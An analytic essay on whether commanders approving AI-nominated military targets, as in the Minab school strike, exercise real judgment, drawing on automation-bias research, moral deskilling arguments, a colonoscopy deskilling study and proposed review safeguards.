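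In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Preparing target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but now mostly took minutes. Nobody from the teams that assess the risk to civilians had reviewed the site, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

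Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm. Staff who assumed the records were current because Maven gave no warning made an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not detect such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The commanders in CNN's account did nearly the opposite by going ahead despite an automated warning. Both accounts could be true of the same strike.

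It is still unclear whether AI played any part in nominating the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. The New Indian Express says available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. But two summaries of Bloomberg's investigation, by Zee News and in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, describe only the staff's overreliance on Maven and do not mention a recommendation.

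The public also does not know what was on the approving commander's screen or how long the commander looked at it. The Pentagon's report might include this information, but officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

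If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders judged that speed was worth the risk of attacking from old records. They authored that decision and should answer for it. But the decision covered a whole class of targets, and apparently nobody who approved the strike on Minab knew a school was there. Separately, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

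### Approval, accuracy and judgment

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). An approval button records that somebody agreed to a strike, but not what she took into account.

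How often people agree with the software does not reveal this either. Suppose 950 of the software's 1,000 nominations are correct, and three officers each approve 950 of the 1,000.

| How the officer decides | Approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Studies every nomination and catches every error | 950 | 0 |
| Rejects one nomination in twenty at random | 950 | about 48 |
| Follows a second program that happens never to be wrong | 950 | 0 |

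All three officers agree with the software equally often. An army that later learned what each target really was could pick out the second officer, but could not distinguish the first from the third. It also could not tell from the third officer's perfect record whether she had grounds for relying on the second program or followed it only because somebody had installed it on her computer.

The experiments also don't test how people judge whether a target is worth striking, which is the question that matters most to the people in the warehouse. They score participants on whether they can tell an enemy from a friend or a civilian, and each round has a correct answer. A cadet could identify all ten aircraft correctly and resist every piece of bad advice without ever deciding whether one of them was worth shooting down. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers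 whether forces could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. He imagines a lawful strike on an enemy commander in a crowded district, and notes that lawful strikes can still split a coalition or lose an army the cooperation of local people. There is no answer key for whether forces should strike, or for whether destroying a truck is worth two lives.

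## Whether habitual approval erodes moral skill, and whether aids can build it

A commander who approves targets every night may gradually get worse at judging whether they are worth striking. Philosophers call this moral deskilling, the loss of practical moral judgment through disuse. If it happens, giving her an hour and a complete list will not make the decision fully hers, because she will no longer be good at weighing what is on it.

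### How people acquire moral skill

Vallor (2013) applied the idea to armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue*. She follows Aristotle, who thought that people acquire virtues by practising them. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from an honest person, and in time learns whom to tell, when and how much. Aristotle called the judgement that guides such choices *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Good intentions can't replace it. A commander who wants to spare civilians may still not realise that a street will be crowded because it is market day.

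Vallor's main point about supervision is that a person is fit to overrule a decision only if she has become expert at making such decisions herself. Becoming expert takes repeated practice, the chance to learn from successes and mistakes, and correction from people who already have the expertise. If software makes the decisions and officers only approve them, future supervisors will never have made the kind of decisions they are supposed to check. An army could have this problem even if nobody's skill declined. A colonel who spent twenty years choosing targets with a human staff might supervise the software well, but the lieutenant who replaces her may have worked only from ranked lists.

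One of Vallor's examples is a West Point algorithm that ranks targets in a terrorist network by value. It tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She imagines officers also relying on such programs to decide whether to kill or capture a target, when, and with which weapon, and asks what moral skills those officers would still need.

Vallor argues that experts can quickly see what to do because of their earlier practice. This is a reply to critics who might object that little would change, since soldiers have always had to make quick decisions. If Vallor is right, ten minutes may be enough for a commander who has weighed hundreds of strikes, but not for one who has only approved them.

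Vallor also thinks losing moral skill would matter even if machines chose targets as well as people or better. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship, which people value even when factories make equally good furniture. The family in the warehouse have a more practical stake in the commander's skill if she is the one who has to notice when the software is wrong.

Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* credits the idea to a later paper by Vallor, from 2015. The title of Vallor's paper mentions "upskilling" as well as deskilling because she thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills.

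### Practical wisdom and opaque software

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply a similar argument to decision-support systems that hide how they reach their recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, *InterAgency Journal*, 2026). They argue that officers form habits whether or not they deliberate, so repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgment does. An aid could therefore improve a commander's immediate decisions while weakening the commander's ability to decide.

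They compare the temptation to accept a quick, technically correct answer with Aristotle's *akrasia*, or weakness of will. But they don't want armies to give up AI, and they say an officer who routinely ignores a tool that would improve her decisions may lack prudence.

Their argument depends less on opacity than they suggest. On their account, habitual deference erodes moral skill, and people can also defer to software they could understand. A commander who never looks at a ranking rule she could inspect gets no more practice than one who cannot see it. Opacity does add a difficulty, because a commander who cannot see the rule cannot compare her own reasons with the basis for the software's ranking and learn from the differences.

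### From approval to lost skill

The argument has four steps, and they have very different support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officers approve machine-made nominations quickly and in large numbers | Wartime reporting describes this, but armies dispute some of the details |
| They weigh fewer strikes for themselves | Plausible, but a log of approvals cannot establish it |
| They become worse at weighing strikes | Vallor and Ringquist and Thompson argue for this but report no measurements |
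| They approve strikes they would once have refused | The experiments on human review measure how people identify targets, not whether they think a target is worth striking |

Approving more strikes does not necessarily give a commander more practice in moral judgment. Suppose her staff used to bring her four proposed strikes a week, and she discussed each for half an hour. With the software she decides on twelve nominations a night, or 84 a week, which is 21 times as many. But if she only checks that each label looks right, she never practises weighing lives against military gain. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it.

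The third step assumes that commanders had the skill to begin with. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about much else, agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they can learn from the results. A firefighter finds out whether the floor collapsed, but a commander often gets no such feedback on a strike, so she may not have learned much from the older way of choosing targets either.

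Vallor could reply that commanders used to get feedback from the lawyers and senior officers who argued with them. If so, an army could lose moral skill by cutting the staff who raise objections, even if no officer's judgment got worse. US Central Command's civilian-risk team, for example, had shrunk sharply before the Minab strike.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest measured case comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The date of each examination then determined whether the software was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

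*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in unaided examinations from about three months before AI was introduced and about three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
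|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

In unaided examinations the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, but that difference was not significant.

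The software may not have caused the fall. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for most growths. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues say some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

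Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for American gastroenterologists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two patient groups probably differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Other researchers followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no evidence of deskilling. Scientific American reports that Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, wants more studies to confirm the effect.

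Doctors can benefit from an aid while using it and still become worse at working without it. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI software and 36.7 per cent when they did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where the software helped doctors regardless of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the benefit, because exposure to AI may have made the unaided doctors worse. Zhou thinks that suspicion is hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

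It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. Doctors who had only stopped trying as hard could recover as soon as someone pointed it out, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Similarly, the commander has less excuse if she could still weigh two deaths against the rockets but no longer bothers to than if years of approving lists have left her unable to do it well.

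### Why polyps are weak evidence about proportionality

A laboratory examination can establish whether a growth was an adenoma, but there is no comparable test for whether a strike was proportionate. Searching for polyps is also a narrow skill because the doctor always knows what she is looking for, whereas the commander's reason to refuse might be a school, a market, a ceasefire due at dawn or something nobody has thought of.

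Moral skill could therefore be more fragile than skill at finding polyps, because commanders get less correction than doctors. But it could also be more durable, because doctors look for polyps only at work, whereas a commander also makes moral judgments when she disciplines a soldier or settles a quarrel between her children. It is uncertain whether that practice helps her judge an air strike.

Research on pilots is another reason not to generalise from one skill to another. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

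The colonoscopy study is most relevant to one part of moral skill, noticing things. If the commander gets used to looking only where the software draws its yellow box, she may miss the children's bicycles leaning against the warehouse. The study is much less informative about how she weighs the children's lives once she has noticed the bicycles.

Researchers could test that weighing without knowing the right verdict. They could assign some officers to approve machine-made lists for a year and others to plan strikes with a staff for the same period. Before and after, both groups would judge pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the launcher still has rockets. If only the first group became less likely to notice the difference or explain why it mattered, that would be direct evidence of moral deskilling.

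### Whether aids free attention for moral questions

Supporters of decision aids reply that software can give commanders more practice at moral judgment by relieving them of other work. A commander who no longer has to identify every vehicle has more time to ask whether a strike is worth the harm. Vallor is open to this, and suggests that AI could point out morally important features of the battlefield or give soldiers feedback on how well their decisions match norms of honour and restraint.

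Whether this happens depends on how the army uses the time saved. Suppose the commander spends 30 of her 50 seconds per nomination identifying the object and 20 deciding whether to strike it. Better software cuts identification to 10 seconds, which leaves 40 for the decision. If the army then raises the list from twelve nominations to twenty, she has 30 seconds for each, which again leaves 20 for the decision.

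If the army keeps the list at twelve, the reply is strong. Someone who spends her whole shift identifying trucks gets little moral practice either, so doing more by hand doesn't guarantee skill. Vallor herself suggests automating only tasks that people do so badly that they make morally intolerable errors, while giving soldiers ample opportunity to exercise judgment elsewhere.

### Boosts as an alternative to nudges

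Most features of the commander's screen steer or inform her decision, but designers could also try to make her better at deciding. Schmidt and Engelen quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wished he "could be made a better chooser" instead of having others take advantage of his thoughtlessness. They also report a worry, close to Vallor's, that people who are constantly steered never develop their own judgment.

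In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed an alternative called a boost, which builds a person's competence to decide instead of steering the decision. Stefan Herzog and Hertwig write in *Boosting* (2025) that boosts aim to foster people's agency, self-control and ability to make informed decisions. The approach draws on the ecological account of rationality, which Andreas Schmidt uses to defend nudges.

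| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How someone presents the options | What the person knows or can do |
| What happens when it ends | Behaviour usually returns to what it was | A lasting boost leaves the competence behind |
| Whether the person must cooperate | No, it can work without her noticing | Yes, she has to learn the skill and choose to use it |
| Example | A default that preselects the smallest suitable bomb | Training the commander to work out which weapon would endanger fewest people |

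Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use the second row as a test. If a successful intervention's effect persists after the intervention ends, it was probably a boost, other things being equal. The test has exceptions, because a commander might keep choosing small bombs out of habit after the default is removed, and some boosts help only while a particular aid is in front of her.

Boosts work only if the commander cooperates, which makes them attractive to anyone who cares about authorship. A designer can use a nudge to get more strikes approved without the commander knowing. A skill she has learned is harder for the designer to misuse, because she can apply it to whatever she likes, including the designer's own claims. According to Schmidt and Engelen, even supporters of nudging can accept some reason to prefer informing or persuading people where that works.

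### Reading a label in natural frequencies

Suppose a classifier labels people in a district as fighters or civilians. Its makers say that it flags 90 per cent of fighters and only 5 per cent of civilians, and that 2 per cent of people in the district are fighters. When the commander sees that it has flagged a man, she might well conclude that he is about 90 per cent likely to be a fighter.

Natural frequencies express the same information as counts of people:

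- Of 1,000 people in the district, 20 are fighters and 980 are civilians.
- The classifier flags 18 of the 20 fighters.
- It also flags 49 of the 980 civilians.

It therefore flags 18 + 49 = 67 people, and 18 of them are fighters. The chance that a flagged man is a fighter is 18 / 67, or about 27 per cent. Someone who works with percentages has to use Bayes' rule:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

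The two calculations are equivalent, but the counts already include how rare fighters are, so the commander only has to add and divide. She can also redo the calculation when circumstances change. In a camp where 200 of every 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier would flag 180 fighters and 40 civilians, so about 82 per cent of the people flagged would be fighters.

Counts also make the moral question harder to overlook. If the army attacked all 67 flagged people, it would attack 49 civilians to reach 18 fighters. The commander could take "27 per cent" for one more technical figure on the screen, but the count makes it plain that she has to answer for 49 people. She still has to decide what to do, because the arithmetic doesn't settle that.

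Experiments partly support the method. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved problems like this 16 per cent of the time when given probabilities and 46 per cent when given natural frequencies. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined many such studies and found rates of about 4 and 24 per cent, so most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

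Displaying the counts on the commander's screen would be a short-term boost, because it would help her only while they were there. Teaching her to turn percentages into counts would help her for longer. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that people who learned to do this retained the skill better than people who learned Bayes' rule.

### Training beforehand and prompts at the screen

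The commander could learn natural frequencies in a classroom months before she sees a target. Designers can also put a prompt on the screen that makes her think when she decides. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues mention it as a possible protection against deskilling.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestion: after people had given their own answer, after a wait, or only on request. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

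For the truck, the system might prompt the commander to state how many civilian deaths she would accept to destroy a loaded rocket launcher, before showing her the estimate of two. This would take perhaps 20 seconds. Answering for all twelve nominations would take about four of her ten minutes, so the designers might reserve the prompt for strikes that endanger civilians.

A prompt also works on a commander who would never have volunteered for a course, at least until she starts typing the same number every time. Training takes no time during the shift, but she has to remember to apply it. Prompts and training could reinforce each other. Answering the prompt every night would give her the practice that Vallor thinks moral skill requires, and a lawyer and a more experienced officer could provide the correction by going through some of her answers with her each week.

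Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers train both with and without AI, because they may lose access to it in war and because enemies can learn its limits. The colonoscopy study suggests this may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without the software, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If exposure to AI caused the fall, regular unaided practice did not prevent it, perhaps because nobody was checking how well the doctors did.

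Vallor doubts that wargames and simulators can reproduce the moral gravity of real decisions, which is a reasonable doubt about officers who have never faced one. But a simulation has an advantage over war, because its designers know who is in the warehouse and can tell the commander afterwards. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often, which may also be evidence that military training helps.

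### Time and motivation

The usual objection to boosts is that people need time and motivation to acquire and use them. Schmidt and Engelen note that supporters of nudging point to cases where people don't respond to information. If drivers ignore a sign that warns of a dangerous curve, painting lines on the road to slow them down may save more lives than a better driving course.

The objection is weaker for an officer than for a driver. The army can pay her to attend the course and test her afterwards, and she has a duty to be competent. But the army can't order her to care about the answer, and an officer whose superiors count her approvals has a reason not to do the sum. With fifty seconds per nomination, she may not have time to do it anyway. The army could display the counts so that she has less to work out, and use the prompt only for strikes where her judgment matters most.

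Even a well-trained and willing commander can't turn the classifier's output into natural frequencies unless somebody has measured how many civilians it flags in districts like this one. Skill at reading labels also wouldn't help her find the fuel depot that the filter left off her list. An army that relied on boosts alone could blame her for failing to use her training when the fault lay with the filter, the missing test results or the ten-minute limit.

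## How to tell a choice from a ratification

An army that wants to know whether its commanders judge targets or merely approve them needs something it can check at a real command post. The most developed starting point is the philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to people who act through machines. The account has two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

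### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires the outcome to respond to the relevant human reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises with temperature but not with humidity. A strike should likewise depend on how many people are in the warehouse and not on the colour of a border.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise if the facts had been different. If a commander uses software to find out whether children are at a target, the software must report them when they are there and not when they aren't, across a wide range of situations. One program trained to tell wolves from huskies classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves and would have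 labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) divides the condition into world-tracking and reason-tracking. A map that omits a school fails at world-tracking, while a ranking that gives each civilian a weight of 0.5 when the commander would have chosen 2 fails at reason-tracking.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Investigators could check for this by asking everyone from the engineer to the commander what the software gets wrong in towns and who would be held responsible for a mistake, then seeing whether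 any one person answers both questions well.

A command post could meet both conditions for human control even if its commander only ratifies. The system must track human reasons, but these can be a designer's or a lawmaker's. Suppose a colonel wrote the ranking rule, knows its flaws and accepts the blame for them. People then control the system in the required sense, even if the commander who approves the truck as a target contributes nothing. The army needs evidence about her own decisions to find out whether she is exercising judgment.

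### Three reviewers

The easiest evidence to collect is how often she approves. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them mistakenly, and three reviewers go through them. The figures for reviewers A and C are averages.

| Reviewer | Rejects | Mistakes removed | Sound nominations lost | Approval rate | Mistakes among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at random | 1 | 9 | 99% | 10% |
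| B | 80 mistaken and 20 sound | 80 | 20 | 90% | 2.2% |
| C | 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |

B and C approve nominations at the same rate, but only B judges them. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations had been mistaken, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99 per cent, the same share as A.

Counting the mistakes each reviewer catches is not enough, because C could match B's 80 by rejecting 800 nominations at random, 720 of them sound. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to human oversight, separates the ability to tell mistakes from sound nominations from the readiness to reject. The usual measure of the ability is

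d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

where H is the share of mistaken nominations that the reviewer rejects, F is the share of sound ones she rejects, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A and C the two shares are equal, so d′ is zero. For B it is 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical illustration in which reviewers catch 21.5 per cent of errors while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sound work. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors, but they are no more skilled at telling errors from sound work (d′ is about 0.86 in both cases).

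An army can calculate d′ only if it knows which nominations were mistaken, and it often never finds out. Airports have a similar problem because real bombs rarely turn up in luggage, so many insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and record which screeners notice them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative library of test items. Later research suggests that about 100 planted images give a fairly reliable score. At one false nomination a night, scoring a commander would take more than three months, and the software would have to block the strike whenever she approved a false one. Testing her in exercises would be quicker and safer.

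Planted errors also measure only how well she detects the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A good score doesn't show how she got it, since she might be following a second program.

### From checklists to signs

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems (the Act exempts military ones). An inspector could settle for a checklist, asking, for example, whether the overseer has a stop button and has heard of automation bias. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box without anyone ever catching an error. Testing whether people do catch errors gives better evidence but takes much more money and expertise.

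Researchers have begun such work on partly automated cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. An army could replay nominations from past nights to its commanders and look for four signs of judgment:

- The commander's decisions change when the evidence changes.
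- They stay the same when the order of the list changes.
- She can give a reason that is not the score.
- She can ask for what the filter removed.

### Changing the evidence

Researchers could look for the first sign by altering one fact in a nomination, such as the truck's load, and keeping everything else the same. They would need many different cases, because the commander would recognise the truck the second time. They would also have to vary the confidence score separately from the evidence. The approval rates in this table are invented.

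| What the screen shows | Commander who judges the image | Commander who follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets, score 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| Rockets, score 0.60 | 80% | 30% |
| Pipes, score 0.90 | 10% | 90% |
| Pipes, score 0.60 | 5% | 30% |

On most nights the score is high when the load is rockets and low when it is pipes, so the two commanders would be hard to tell apart, just as the husky program seemed good at recognizing wolves. The difference becomes obvious only when the score doesn't match the image.

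A commander who follows the score may still have good grounds for deferring to it. If so, she should stop deferring when she learns that nobody has tested the scores in towns. She should also respond to facts relevant to the part of the decision she must make herself. If the researchers raise the expected civilian deaths from two to twelve and she approves just as often, the expected deaths are probably not affecting her decision.

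A commander who responds to evidence may still have bad values. She could refuse a strike that would kill twelve people and see nothing to weigh in one that would kill eleven. She may also take more care in a replay, with researchers watching and no rockets falling, than she does on an ordinary night.

### Changing the order

Some weeks later, the commander could review the same nominations in reverse order. People are inconsistent even when the order stays the same, so the researchers would need to compare this with a repeat in the original order. If 6 per cent of her decisions change in the original order and 16 per cent change in the reverse order, reversing the order accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of the change.

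The repeat would also expose reviewer C, because someone who rejects a random tenth of the list each time will change on average 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of his decisions, whatever the order. But a reviewer who approves everything would pass, because he would never change a decision. Consistency is therefore a sign of judgment only in someone whose decisions also change with the evidence.

### Asking for a reason

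A commander who judged the truck for herself should be able to give reasons for the strike beyond the truck's score and rank, for instance that waiting for the street to empty would have given the crew time to fire again.

But people can invent reasons afterwards without realising it. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

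Researchers should test the commander's reason by changing the fact she cites. If she says she approved the strike because the crew was about to fire, they can give her a similar case in which the launcher is empty. If she approves that strike too and gives a different reason, the first reason probably mattered little. If she can't give a reason at all, that is weak evidence that she only ratified the machine's choice, because an experienced officer may judge well without being able to explain how.

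### Asking for what the filter removed

An inspector can find out in minutes whether the commander can open the 388 discarded detections. To learn whether she ever does, the army would have to check its logs for how often she looked and whether looking ever changed a decision. In an exercise, it could also count how many commanders find the fuel depot.

Missing information is hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information without adding anything false. The study tested AI reviewers, but a commander has the same difficulty with a list on which every item looks right.

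Suppose a filter discards all targets outside towns before reviewer B sees the nominations. Of the 900 she approves, 880 are sound. Her decisions change with the evidence and stay the same when the list is reversed, and she explains them well. But in 200 cases, a strike outside the town would have achieved as much with less danger to civilians. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". Her approvals respond to the targets she sees, but the campaign does not respond to her wider aim of sparing the residents.

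Testing B on her own lists would never reveal this, so someone else has to examine what the filter discarded. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of one night's 400 detections would need 67 minutes, and an army could spare the time for one list a week. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight, to distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. B is close to that position in the 200 cases where she never saw the safer target.

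### Talbert's safeguards

Talbert, who described the triage trap, proposes three safeguards to protect human judgment when software sets the pace:

- The person who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the strike.
- The screen should hide the confidence score until the reviewer has recorded an initial judgment.
- Whoever authorises the strike should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

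He reports no trial of them, but it is possible to ask which of the four signs each would improve.

One safeguard is to separate finding a target from authorising the strike. The commander with twelve nominations already has this safeguard, because software and analysts found the truck, but she could still merely ratify their nomination. A second person helps if they have evidence of their own, but they may also be less careful because somebody else has looked. Talbert himself lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He accepts that separation takes staff and time, and suggests a short break or a second check for small units.

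Withholding the score at first does more to make the commander respond to the evidence, since she has to look at the image before she knows the number. The log also records whether she changed her mind after seeing the score, for example by first rejecting the truck as a target and then approving it when 0.90 appeared.

But Talbert would still show her the recommendation first. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with every design, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Their threshold, measured in the same units as d′, was 0.19 lower than for people without AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of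 uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect their thresholds.

The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, not commanders approving air strikes, but the result suggests that hiding the score would remove only part of the software's influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends getting people's judgment before they see any recommendation. That is difficult with a target list, because every nomination is already a recommendation. Designers could mix three discarded detections, unmarked, in with the twelve nominations. Any of the three that the commander approved would go to further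 review instead of a strike. At fifty seconds each, the extra detections would add two and a half minutes.

Requiring the commander to write a one-sentence rationale for each approval could lead her to find a reason before she acts, when it can still change her mind. It could also become a ritual, as Talbert warns, with "hostile launcher, imminent threat" under every approval. An auditor could test for this by shuffling twelve of her sentences and asking another officer to match them to their targets. If the sentences are interchangeable, the officer will get one right on average, the same as by guessing. If the officer matches ten or more, the sentences at least concern particular targets, though she may only have copied details from the screen.

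*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would require documented reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the software, and audits of a sample of agreements. An army that asked for reasons only when a commander refused would encourage her to approve. Talbert's rule encourages refusal, which seems right for strikes that endanger civilians, although a refusal can also lead to deaths if the launcher is loaded.

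These safeguards also take some of the time they are meant to protect. If an initial judgment takes 10 seconds and a sentence 15, doing both for all twelve targets would take five of the commander's ten minutes. That would leave 25 seconds for each target, hardly more than the 20 that officers reportedly spent on each person in Gaza. Using the safeguards only for the six nominations that are not vehicles in the open would take two and a half minutes. Talbert wants to slow only decisions with irreversible consequences and would relax the rules for missile defence, where seconds matter. For planned strikes, the army could give the commander more time.

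None of the three safeguards would show her the fuel depot. Talbert recognises this, and wants military doctrine to specify when software must present rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. That requirement could become a ritual too, if the software put a hopeless alternative beside each target, like the surrender option in Kissinger's joke. If commanders never chose the alternative in a thousand nominations, either the software's first choices were excellent or the alternatives were not serious options. The officer who reviews the discarded detections each week could help find out which.
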